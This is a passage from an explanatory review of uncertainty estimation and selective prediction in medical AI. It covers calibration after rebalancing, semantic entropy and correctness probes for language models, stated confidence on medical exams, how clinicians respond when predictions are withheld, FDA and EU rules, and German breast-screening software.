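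MedFuse's results fit this explanation. With the extra weight, its AUROC barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.742, while its selective AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.764. Selective AUROC rose for all 16 conditions that affected less than 23% of patients, most of all for stroke (0.560 to 0.872), and fell for eight of the nine more common conditions. DrFuse and MeTra also improved, but their selective AUROC only rose to about the level of their ordinary AUROC, so withholding answers still brought no average gain by this measure. Lechuga López and colleagues consider the benefits limited because few of the changes for individual conditions were statistically significant.

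Average calibration error rose from 2.08% to 4.88%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well). It improved from 0.496 to 0.215 for patients with a condition, but worsened from 0.063 to 0.195 for patients without one. For heart attacks, the overall score worsened from 0.080 to 0.208. Telling every patient that the risk was 9% would have scored about 0.084.

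Earlier work on clinical risk models found similar harms from rebalancing the training data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested rebalancing with logistic regression. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of rebalancing methods, the study found that rebalancing made models strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome and didn't raise AUROC. Moving the cutoff improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity just as much as rebalancing did. The review also describes a study of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, in which rebalancing led to overestimated risks and generally didn't raise AUROC. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that calibration got steadily worse as developers oversampled the rarer class more heavily.

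A hospital could get the same change in ranking without distorting the probabilities by measuring how far each raw score is from its decision cutoff. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence this way on chest X-rays. With a cutoff of 0.08 in the calibrated example, the patients at 0.10 are the closest, so the screen withholds them first and AUROC again rises to 0.84. Doctors still see the correct risk of 10% for these patients. The review takes longer, though, because doctors must check 300 patients, 30 of them ill, while the entropy screen would first send them 100 patients, 40 of them ill. The hospital would also have to act on the "yes" answers at 0.40, most of which are false alarms.

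### Rarity or a shortcut?

Moving the cutoff doesn't help much when a model relies on a shortcut. A model that detects chest drains can rank a patient with an untreated effusion below a healthy patient with a drain, and moving the cutoff leaves that order unchanged. This can happen even when effusions are common. When a condition is rare and the model uses no shortcut, it may rank patients well, as MedFuse did for stroke, and the problem is that uncertainty is measured around 0.5.

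Comparing how often the model misses ill patients with and without the suspected shortcut can distinguish the two problems. If it mainly misses patients without the shortcut, the shortcut is probably responsible. Class-specific calibration error can't distinguish the problems, because both can lead the model to give ill patients a confident "no".

Conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical system, would be a good condition to try this on. They were the only condition below 23% for which MedFuse's selective AUROC didn't fall. The X-ray model recognised them with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.627 for the records model, which is surprising for an electrical fault. A likely explanation is that many of these patients had pacemakers, which are easy to see on an X-ray. The model could then give a confident "yes" for patients whom doctors had already treated and a confident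 "no" for those still undiagnosed, while selective AUROC remained good. The study didn't test this, but separate results for patients with and without a pacemaker would show whether it happens.

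## Medical questions answered by language models

The intensive care models answered yes or no for each condition, so their entropy came from two probabilities. A language model that writes its diagnosis in free text has no fixed list of answers. It can call the same disease "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" or "acute MI", which splits its probability among these wordings. Entropy computed over the wordings can therefore be high even when the model always names the same disease.

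### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. The researcher asks the question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second, smaller language model groups two answers together if each implies the other. The researcher then calculates entropy from the share of answers in each group.

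Suppose ten samples for a patient with chest pain come out as follows.

| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack | 3 | Heart attack |
| Myocardial infarction | 2 | Heart attack |
| Acute MI | 2 | Heart attack |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | Clot in the lung |
| Blood clot in the lung | 1 | Clot in the lung |

Entropy is 1.557 nats over the five wordings and 0.611 nats over the two meanings, which have shares of 0.7 and 0.3. Two answers share a meaning only if each implies the other, so "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" count as different meanings, because pneumonia need not be bacterial.

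Entropy over wordings can be much higher than entropy over clinical categories. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Mistral Large diagnosed one case of heart disease 500 times. In one set-up, it used three wordings, with an entropy of 1.145 bits (0.79 nats), but all three belonged to the same clinical category, so the entropy over categories was zero.

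If all ten sampled answers are "heart attack" but the patient has a clot in the lung, semantic entropy is still zero. Zero is the lowest possible score, so any threshold that releases some answers will release this one. A model can score zero without being certain. If it has a 90% chance of giving the same wrong diagnosis in each sample, all ten samples will contain that diagnosis about 35% of the time. With five samples, this rises to about 59%.

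Confidently wrong answers are likely when the training text contains a common mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but entropy separated them with an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

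### Adding a correctness probe

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with a classifier of this kind, called a correctness probe. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes a question. The probe is a logistic regression that uses one layer's numbers from just before the model starts its answer to estimate the probability that the answer will be right. It is trained on questions whose answers have already been marked right or wrong.

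The researchers tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, BioASQ covers biomedical research, and MedicalQA has medical exam questions without the answer options. They computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers per question. A language model graded a separate answer, generated with less randomness, against a reference answer. They trained the probe on 700 questions from each dataset, used 150 to choose thresholds, and tested on the remaining 150.

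The table gives error-detection AUROCs. The combined score is a second logistic regression that takes semantic entropy and the probe's output.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
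| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 40.4% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 36.4% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 50.3% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
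| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

On TriviaQA, the probe did better for Qwen, and semantic entropy did better for Ministral and Llama. With only 150 test questions, most of these AUROCs have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.06, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

### The error floor

For Qwen on TriviaQA, a large share of the answers had entropy at or near zero, including both right and wrong ones. The probe gave these answers a wide range of risk scores, and the wrong ones often scored higher.

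A cluster of answers at zero entropy limits how safe an entropy screen can be. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that releases anything releases all 400, with an error rate of 15%. A hospital that wants an error rate of at most 5% can't reach it with this score, however many answers it withholds. A second score that ranks the 400 answers could lower the rate.

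Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral on BioASQ. With semantic entropy or either of the two less computationally demanding entropy-based scores they tried, the error rate fell to 15% only when the model answered very few questions. When they set a threshold to meet a strict target error rate, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Adding the probe lowered the floor.

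Small calibration sets can also cause a threshold to miss its target. If 15% of answers below a threshold are wrong in the long run, and 20 calibration answers fall below it, there is an 18% chance that at most one of those 20 is wrong, in which case the threshold appears to meet a 5% error target.

The researchers measured the average gap between target and achieved error rates, over targets from 5% to 30%. For Ministral on BioASQ, the gap was 7.1 percentage points with semantic entropy and 6.1 with the combined score, a small gain given the number of test questions. Excess AURC fell from 0.132 to 0.114.

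### How much the combination helps

The paper describes the combined score as a consistent improvement, but its detailed results are mixed. The combined score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in five of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and in only one of the four that used BioASQ. It had a better excess AURC in seven of the 12, including three of the four that used BioASQ.

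The probe helped much more when the researchers added it to the average log-probability of the words in the answer. AUROC rose in 10 of 12 combinations, for example from 0.504 to 0.756 for Gemma on TriviaQA. This version needs only one answer per question instead of ten extra samples, so it could suit a hospital with little computing power.

The clearest exception was MedicalQA, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target and lowered Ministral's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right, and these models got at least three quarters of the questions wrong.

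The way the researchers trained the combined score may also have contributed. They fitted the second regression, which sets the probe's weight, on the same 700 questions they had used to train the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can look far more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combined score may give it too much weight. The researchers call this a mild source of bias and limited it with strong regularisation. But Ministral's combined score on MedicalQA was much closer to the probe's poor result than to semantic entropy's good one, which suggests the bias may not have been mild. Training the second regression on separate questions would test this.

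The gap figures for MedicalQA are also hard to interpret, because when a screen released no answers, the researchers used the model's overall error rate as the achieved rate. Six of the seven scores they tried on Gemma have the same gap, 65.7 points, which is about Gemma's overall error rate of 82.7% minus the average target. The screens using those six scores probably released no answers at any target, which would make them useless but would also mean they released no errors.

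A hospital would need labelled answers to train the probe. In this study, a language model could label answers by checking them against reference answers, but clinicians would probably have to label the answers to real patients' questions. In Bungert and colleagues' tests, trained scores did worse than plain confidence on unseen types of lung nodule, and a probe could similarly fail on questions unlike those in its training set. The probe also needs access to the model's internal states, which developers of commercial models generally don't provide.

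### A semantic entropy gate in a diagnostic agent

In *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built semantic entropy into a system that interviews patients. One AI agent asks about eight aspects of the symptoms, such as their onset and severity. Five copies of a second agent then each list possible diagnoses, and the system computes semantic entropy over the lists. If the entropy is above 0.5, the system attaches a warning for a third agent, which reviews the diagnosis for safety.

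The researchers divide the entropy by its maximum for the number of groups found, so it runs from 0 to 1. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on 150 simulated patients, the mean entropy was 0.928. For the mean to be that high, at least 129 of the 150 cases (86%) must have been above the threshold, so flagging every case above it saves reviewers little time.

The formula probably explains the high values. It pools every diagnosis on all five lists, so if all five copies list the same three diagnoses, the 15 entries form three equal groups. The entropy is then 1, which means maximum uncertainty, even though the copies agree completely. Comparing whole lists, or only the first diagnosis on each, would avoid this.

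The full system listed the right diagnosis in 49.3% of cases, compared with 38.0% for a basic version without the eight-part interview. But the full system got credit if any of its five lists contained the right diagnosis, while the basic version had only one list. With the eight-part interview and one list, accuracy was 32.7%, so the extra lists may account for the whole gain. The researchers left the safety reviewer out of the test and didn't report whether wrong diagnoses had higher entropy, so the results don't show whether the gate catches errors.

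### Asking the model how sure it is

A commercial model may return only text, in which case the simplest confidence score is a percentage requested in the prompt. *SemioLLM* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach. It gave eight models 1,269 short descriptions of epileptic seizures and asked how likely it was that the seizure had started in each of seven brain regions. The correct region was known because surgeons had removed it and the patients had then been free of seizures for at least a year.

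The researchers calculated a confidence score by rescaling the entropy of the seven stated likelihoods and subtracting it from 1. When they asked GPT-4 directly, its average confidence was 0.44 and its F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) was 52.3%. When they had it reason step by step five times and kept the most typical response, confidence rose to 0.99 but F1 rose only to 53.4%. Confidence had been 0.46 with a single round of step-by-step reasoning. Choosing one response out of five shouldn't by itself raise it to 0.99, so something else in the set-up may have changed.

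For the medical model Med42, adding five worked examples to the prompt raised average confidence from 0.70 to 0.92 but lowered F1 from 45.1% to 31.1%. Always naming the most common region would have scored 38.2%. A confidence threshold chosen for one prompt may therefore not work with another. Because these figures are averages, they don't show how confidence ranked right and wrong answers.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probability it assigns to its answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, after removing the right option. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97.0%, but its average probability for the option it chose was 28.0%, barely above the 25% of an even split. For GPT-4o, the two figures were close, at 86.3% and 88.3%.

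*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* also found that every model's token probabilities had a better Brier score than its stated confidence, on 2,487 US exam questions whose options included the right answer. For GPT-4o the difference was small (0.09 against 0.10).

### Confident errors in stronger models

Confident errors are less common in the strongest models tested, but the decline doesn't closely follow accuracy. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also gave five models 500 of the exam questions with all the options intact. The table shows how many answers were wrong and how many of those would pass a threshold of 0.8 on stated confidence.

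| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that pass | Share of errors that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 86 | 17 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 108 | 90 | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 125 | 111 | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 147 | 124 | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 251 | 249 | 99% |

GPT-5 made 20% fewer errors than GPT-4o and 81% fewer confident errors. Most of the drop in confident errors came from GPT-5 stating lower confidence when it was wrong. The study doesn't report how many of GPT-5's correct answers also had confidence below 80%. The model's mean confidence was 80.9%, so there could be many, and a hospital would have to review those too.

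A larger test on the same question bank found a smaller difference between models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 questions each, then showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
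| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2% |

Within the GPT-5 family, the largest model was the best calibrated. The pattern was weaker across developers, since Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average error across the models of 4.1% for questions about skin and 14.1% for those about social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

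Boie and colleagues wrongly say that a calibration error of 10% means at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has a calibration error of 10% but no confident errors at a threshold of 0.8. Neither study reports an error-detection AUROC, which would measure how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Both studies use exam questions, and the newest models they test date from 2025.

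### When the right answer is missing

GPT-5's advantage shrank when Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for 19.2% of the questions, about half as often as GPT-4o (38.2%). GPT-5's average confidence responded somewhat to the change, falling from 80.9% to 69.1%, but its confident errors rose from 17 to 93 in 500, compared with 214 for GPT-4o.

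The test is somewhat unfair, because it removed only the right option and the questions still contained enough information. A doctor who knew the answer might well refuse to tick "insufficient information". Fazla and colleagues avoided this problem by using "None of the options is correct" as the replacement, and uncertainty barely rose in their test either.

When the right options were present, the strongest warning that details might be missing cut GPT-4o-mini's confident errors from 24.8% of answers to 16.2%. GPT-5's confident errors were already rare and hardly changed. The researchers expected confidence to fall after a warning, but they hadn't removed any clinical details, so a model whose confidence didn't fall wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

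### Ratings that hardly vary

A model's confidence rating cannot help flag wrong answers if it is nearly the same for every patient. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found such uniform ratings in newer models that also accept photographs. On 318 cases, the average ratings of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini were all between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. The ratings were almost unrelated to three dermatologists' confidence in the same cases, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.18. When Gemini gave its top rating, its diagnosis agreed with the dermatologists' 67% of the time.

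Training can make a model's confidence ratings vary more. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trained a language model to set out its diagnostic reasoning in stages and label its confidence low, medium or high. The model diagnosed each of 50 cases five times. Wrong diagnoses labelled high-confidence made up 3.1% of its answers, compared with 17.4% for a version trained in a single stage.

The model achieved this partly by rarely labeling its answers high-confidence. The answers with that label were right 82.2% of the time. Since the wrong ones made up 3.1% of all answers, only about 17% of all answers can have had the label. A hospital that released only those answers would send about five in six cases to a doctor, and nearly one in five of the released diagnoses would still be wrong.

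## What clinicians do when a prediction is withheld

A screen that sends doubtful cases to a doctor improves care only if the doctor handles them well. Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that clinicians who know the model has abstained will decide as they would without AI. Proposals for using these systems often rely on the same assumption. For example, *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images, suggests showing clinicians a recommendation only when the model's confidence passes a threshold.

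Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, studied how 259 US clinicians responded when AI predictions were withheld. Seeing predictions that were mostly wrong made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and hiding those predictions recovered much of the lost accuracy. But when the predictions were hidden, clinicians also missed more treatments than they did without AI.

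### Automation bias

The main reason to hide a doubtful prediction is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

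Other specialties show smaller effects. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy, so they had little sense of when its suggestions were wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described automation bias or similar problems. It also found reports of clinicians who trusted AI too little and dismissed its alerts.

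### Nine patients per clinician

Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to find the causes of acute respiratory failure, a common and often misdiagnosed condition in hospital patients. The researchers wrote 45 vignettes based on real patients, each with the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians rated the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that each of three conditions was contributing, namely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

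The clinicians then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's medical record to establish the correct diagnoses, and a treatment counted as correct if it matched those diagnoses. About three quarters of the clinicians were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who have shorter training.

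All 259 clinicians judged three patients without AI, then six with it. The model combined a DenseNet-121 for the X-ray with a small model for the health records, and scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores, but could still see the scores for the patient's other conditions.

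The researchers selected the predictions to withhold by hand, using the known diagnoses rather than confidence or entropy. The model made 135 predictions (three for each of 45 patients) and was right about 75% of the time. The researchers chose 28 to withhold, about 25 of which were wrong. They always showed the other 107, which the paper calls the accurate subset, although about ten of these were also wrong.

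### Accuracy recovers but missed treatments rise

The table gives the clinicians' results for the 28 conditions whose predictions the researchers withheld from one group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
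| False positives, diagnosis | 27% (14–45) | 43% (26–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| False negatives, diagnosis | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False positives, treatment | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| False negatives, treatment | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions cost clinicians 10 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy and 12 points of treatment accuracy. Withholding them recovered 8 and 5 of those points. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different diagnostic accuracies of 63%, 53% and 62%, with the same pattern.)

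False negatives did not return to their level without AI. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 46% of diagnoses, compared with 39% without AI, and 42% of treatments, compared with 31%. The paper's abstract reports these as relative increases of 18% and 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

The diagnostic results suggest that clinicians became more reluctant to diagnose a condition when the model deferred on it. They diagnosed it less often both in patients who had it (54% instead of 61%) and in those who didn't (21% instead of 27%), so they were about as good as before at telling the two apart. The treatment results are worse, because clinicians missed more of the treatments patients needed but gave unnecessary ones about as often as without AI.

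The three patients judged without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change once AI was introduced. Random assignment applies only to the comparison between the two groups that used AI, and these missed treatments at almost the same rate (41% and 42%). A third group that worked without AI throughout would separate the effect of the deferral message from the effect of order. The 28 conditions were also split roughly evenly between present and absent, so the missed-treatment rates come from only about 14 conditions, each judged by many clinicians.

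The AI still improved diagnostic accuracy overall. On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 86% in both groups. Across both sets, weighted by size, accuracy was about 77% without AI, 80% with every prediction shown and 81% with the 28 predictions withheld.

### Possible explanations

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. They tried to prevent this by requiring participants to answer a question correctly before continuing. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not" believe the patient has the condition. But clinicians could pass this check and still give less thought to a condition with no score beside it.

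Another suggested explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia, heart failure may seem a sufficient explanation. This problem arises only when a model predicts several conditions and withholds some of the predictions. In an earlier study by Bondi and colleagues, people looking for animals in wildlife photographs saw either the whole AI answer or nothing, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong answers.

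The third suggestion is that a deferral makes a case seem harder and prompts slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated cases with deferrals only slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. This explanation also fits the results less well, because a general increase in errors should have raised false positives too.

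### Clinicians new to AI

The rise in missed treatments came mainly from the 181 participants who had never used AI in clinical practice. They missed 30% of treatments without AI and 43% when the model withheld its prediction. Among the 78 who had used AI before, the rate rose from 35% to 37%. This experienced group's treatment accuracy was 52% when wrong predictions were shown and 61% when they were withheld, the same as without AI. Among those new to AI, accuracy rose only from 52% to 55%, compared with 64% without AI.

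The evidence that practice with AI solves the problem is weak. Missed diagnoses rose by 5 points among clinicians experienced with AI and by 8 among the others. The intervals for the two groups overlap widely, and the researchers didn't test the differences because they had too few participants. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, which could explain part of the gap. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might help, and a trial could test that.

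### A better screen than entropy

The hand-picked screen withheld about 25 of the model's roughly 35 wrong predictions and about three right ones. The rule in the brain MRI study caught only about 35% of errors, so an entropy screen in a hospital would probably do worse than the screen these clinicians used.

Clinicians would still see the confident errors that a screen let through, just as the 125 clinicians in the group without withholding did. If a screen caught 35% of the model's errors and clinicians responded as they did in this study, their diagnostic accuracy when the model is wrong would be about 59%, compared with 56% with no screen and 64% with the hand-picked one. Their accuracy might be lower if knowing that the system hides doubtful answers made them trust the visible ones more. Results for the ten or so wrong predictions that everyone saw could show whether this happens, but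 the paper doesn't report them separately.

A real screen also hides many correct answers, which has a cost when clinicians use the model as an adviser. Withholding a mostly wrong prediction raised diagnostic accuracy by about 8 points, while seeing a mostly right one raised it by about 6. If clinicians lose that 6-point benefit whenever the screen hides a right answer, withholding improves overall accuracy only if at least 43% of the hidden answers are wrong:

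share wrong > 6 / (6 + 8) = 0.43

In this study the share was about 89%. The study's wide intervals make the 43% figure very rough. In the retinopathy study, referring 200 of 1,000 photographs might have caught as few as 50 errors, or 25% of those referred. With effects of this size, hiding the model's answer for those 200 would lead to about four more correct decisions on the photographs it got wrong and nine fewer on those it got right. The calculation doesn't apply when the model would otherwise act alone, because referral then adds a human check.

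Jabbour and colleagues ran their study as an online survey, without the time pressure or responsibility of treating a real patient. Clinicians may respond differently in practice, for example in breast screening where the software reports only high-confidence normal results.

### Showing the uncertainty instead

Instead of withholding a prediction, a hospital could display it with its uncertainty. Small studies suggest that clinicians won't always use that information well. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. The study had no comparison group without scores, so it doesn't show whether displaying them helped.

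The researchers then showed the experts an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, experts reported more confidence in the model because the explanation matched what they were also unsure about, so an explanation can make a confident error more persuasive.

How uncertainty is presented also affects whether clinicians use it. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty that is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat each output as either right or wrong. Outside diagnosis, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that displaying a forecast's uncertainty lowered users' confidence in their decisions. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so the drop in confidence is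 a poor indicator of whether the display improved their decisions.

### A warning flag for AI agents

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, July 2026) compared two ways of presenting the same uncertainty in tests of AI agents built on GPT-5.1. No clinicians took part in the decisions, so the results may not apply to them.

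A separate image model examined chest X-rays for eight findings. The researchers measured how much its predictions varied over 30 dropout runs per image. Adding this measure to confidence raised the error-detection AUROC slightly, from 0.74 to 0.77. For each finding, an agent then either accepted the image model's answer or escalated it, for example by requesting a CT scan or a second reading by a radiologist.

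In one version, the agent received the raw prediction and its variation, with reference values for interpreting them. In another, a simple statistical model combined confidence and variation into a flag that read "elevated risk" or "normal". The agent escalated 63% of the image model's errors when it had the raw numbers and 79% when it had the flag. A flag based on confidence alone also beat the raw prediction by 11 percentage points. Much of the benefit therefore came from the format.

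The researchers called a finding unreliable if its variation was above the median. On these findings, the flag reduced confident misdiagnoses from 8.5% to 2.7%. A confident misdiagnosis here is any wrong answer the agent accepted, whatever probability the image model gave it. Most of the drop probably came from the agent accepting fewer answers. It escalated 66% of unreliable findings with the raw numbers and 84% with the flag, so the share it accepted fell from 34% to 16%. If the 8.5% and 2.7% are shares of all unreliable findings, the error rate among accepted answers fell from 25% to about 17%. If that rate had stayed at 25%, confident misdiagnoses would still have fallen to 4%.

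The flag made little difference to misdiagnoses for findings with low variation, which include any errors the image model repeats on every run. The researchers tested the image model on X-rays from the same hospital that supplied its training data, so the flag might work less well at other hospitals.

A clear flag might help clinicians, but it could also change their decisions in unwanted ways, as the deferral message seems to have done. A trial could randomly assign clinicians to see no AI output, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a flag, or a deferral message, and count missed treatments in each group.

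### What developers must tell users

US rules exempt some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses medical images remains a device, so the X-ray tool in the respiratory failure study would count as one. Exempt software must meet four criteria, including that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The National Law Review summarises this criterion as explaining the inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short.

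The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives more detailed recommendations for AI devices. It recommends that labelling explain what the output means and how to use it, and describe all known limitations. Developers should report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for important groups of patients. They should also explain any extra metric that adds context to an output, presumably including a displayed confidence score. If users can change an alert threshold, the developer should describe how changing it could affect their decisions.

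These recommendations are not legally binding, although device labelling must also meet binding rules. The FDA's device centre put the final version on the lower-priority list in its publishing plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it, and, where applicable, to help users interpret the output. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, explicitly requires a confidence score for each answer.

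Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. This requirement addresses the risk that a clinician will follow a wrong answer. The missed treatments in the respiratory failure study occurred when the model gave no answer for the condition, so a developer would need to test separately how clinicians respond to an abstention.

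## Breast screening software that labels confident normals

Some sites in Germany's breast screening programme use software that gives an answer only when its confidence is high. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 and 119 radiologists. Some of its authors work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software.

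Each woman has four X-rays taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either suspects cancer, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

The software gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). The study describes this score as the model's confidence estimate of suspiciousness and doesn't use entropy. Examinations with very low scores get a "normal" label in the radiologists' worklist, and those with very high scores can trigger an alert. The rest get no label. A model tuned for high sensitivity assigns the normal label, and another tuned for high specificity triggers the alert.

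The developers set the cutoffs on older German screening images so that about 60% of examinations would be labelled normal and 1.5% would trigger an alert. The actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, so the cutoffs transferred well. Cutoffs don't always transfer this well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service and found that the system's threshold needed recalibrating.

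Radiologists still read every examination, including those labelled normal. The alert appears only after a radiologist has called an examination normal. It marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion. This order limits automation bias, because radiologists form their own opinion first. They can see the normal label before they open the images, so it lacks this protection.

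### Cancers found after an alert

The researchers put an examination in the software group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted a report through Vara's viewer. This group had 260,739 women, and the control group had 201,079.

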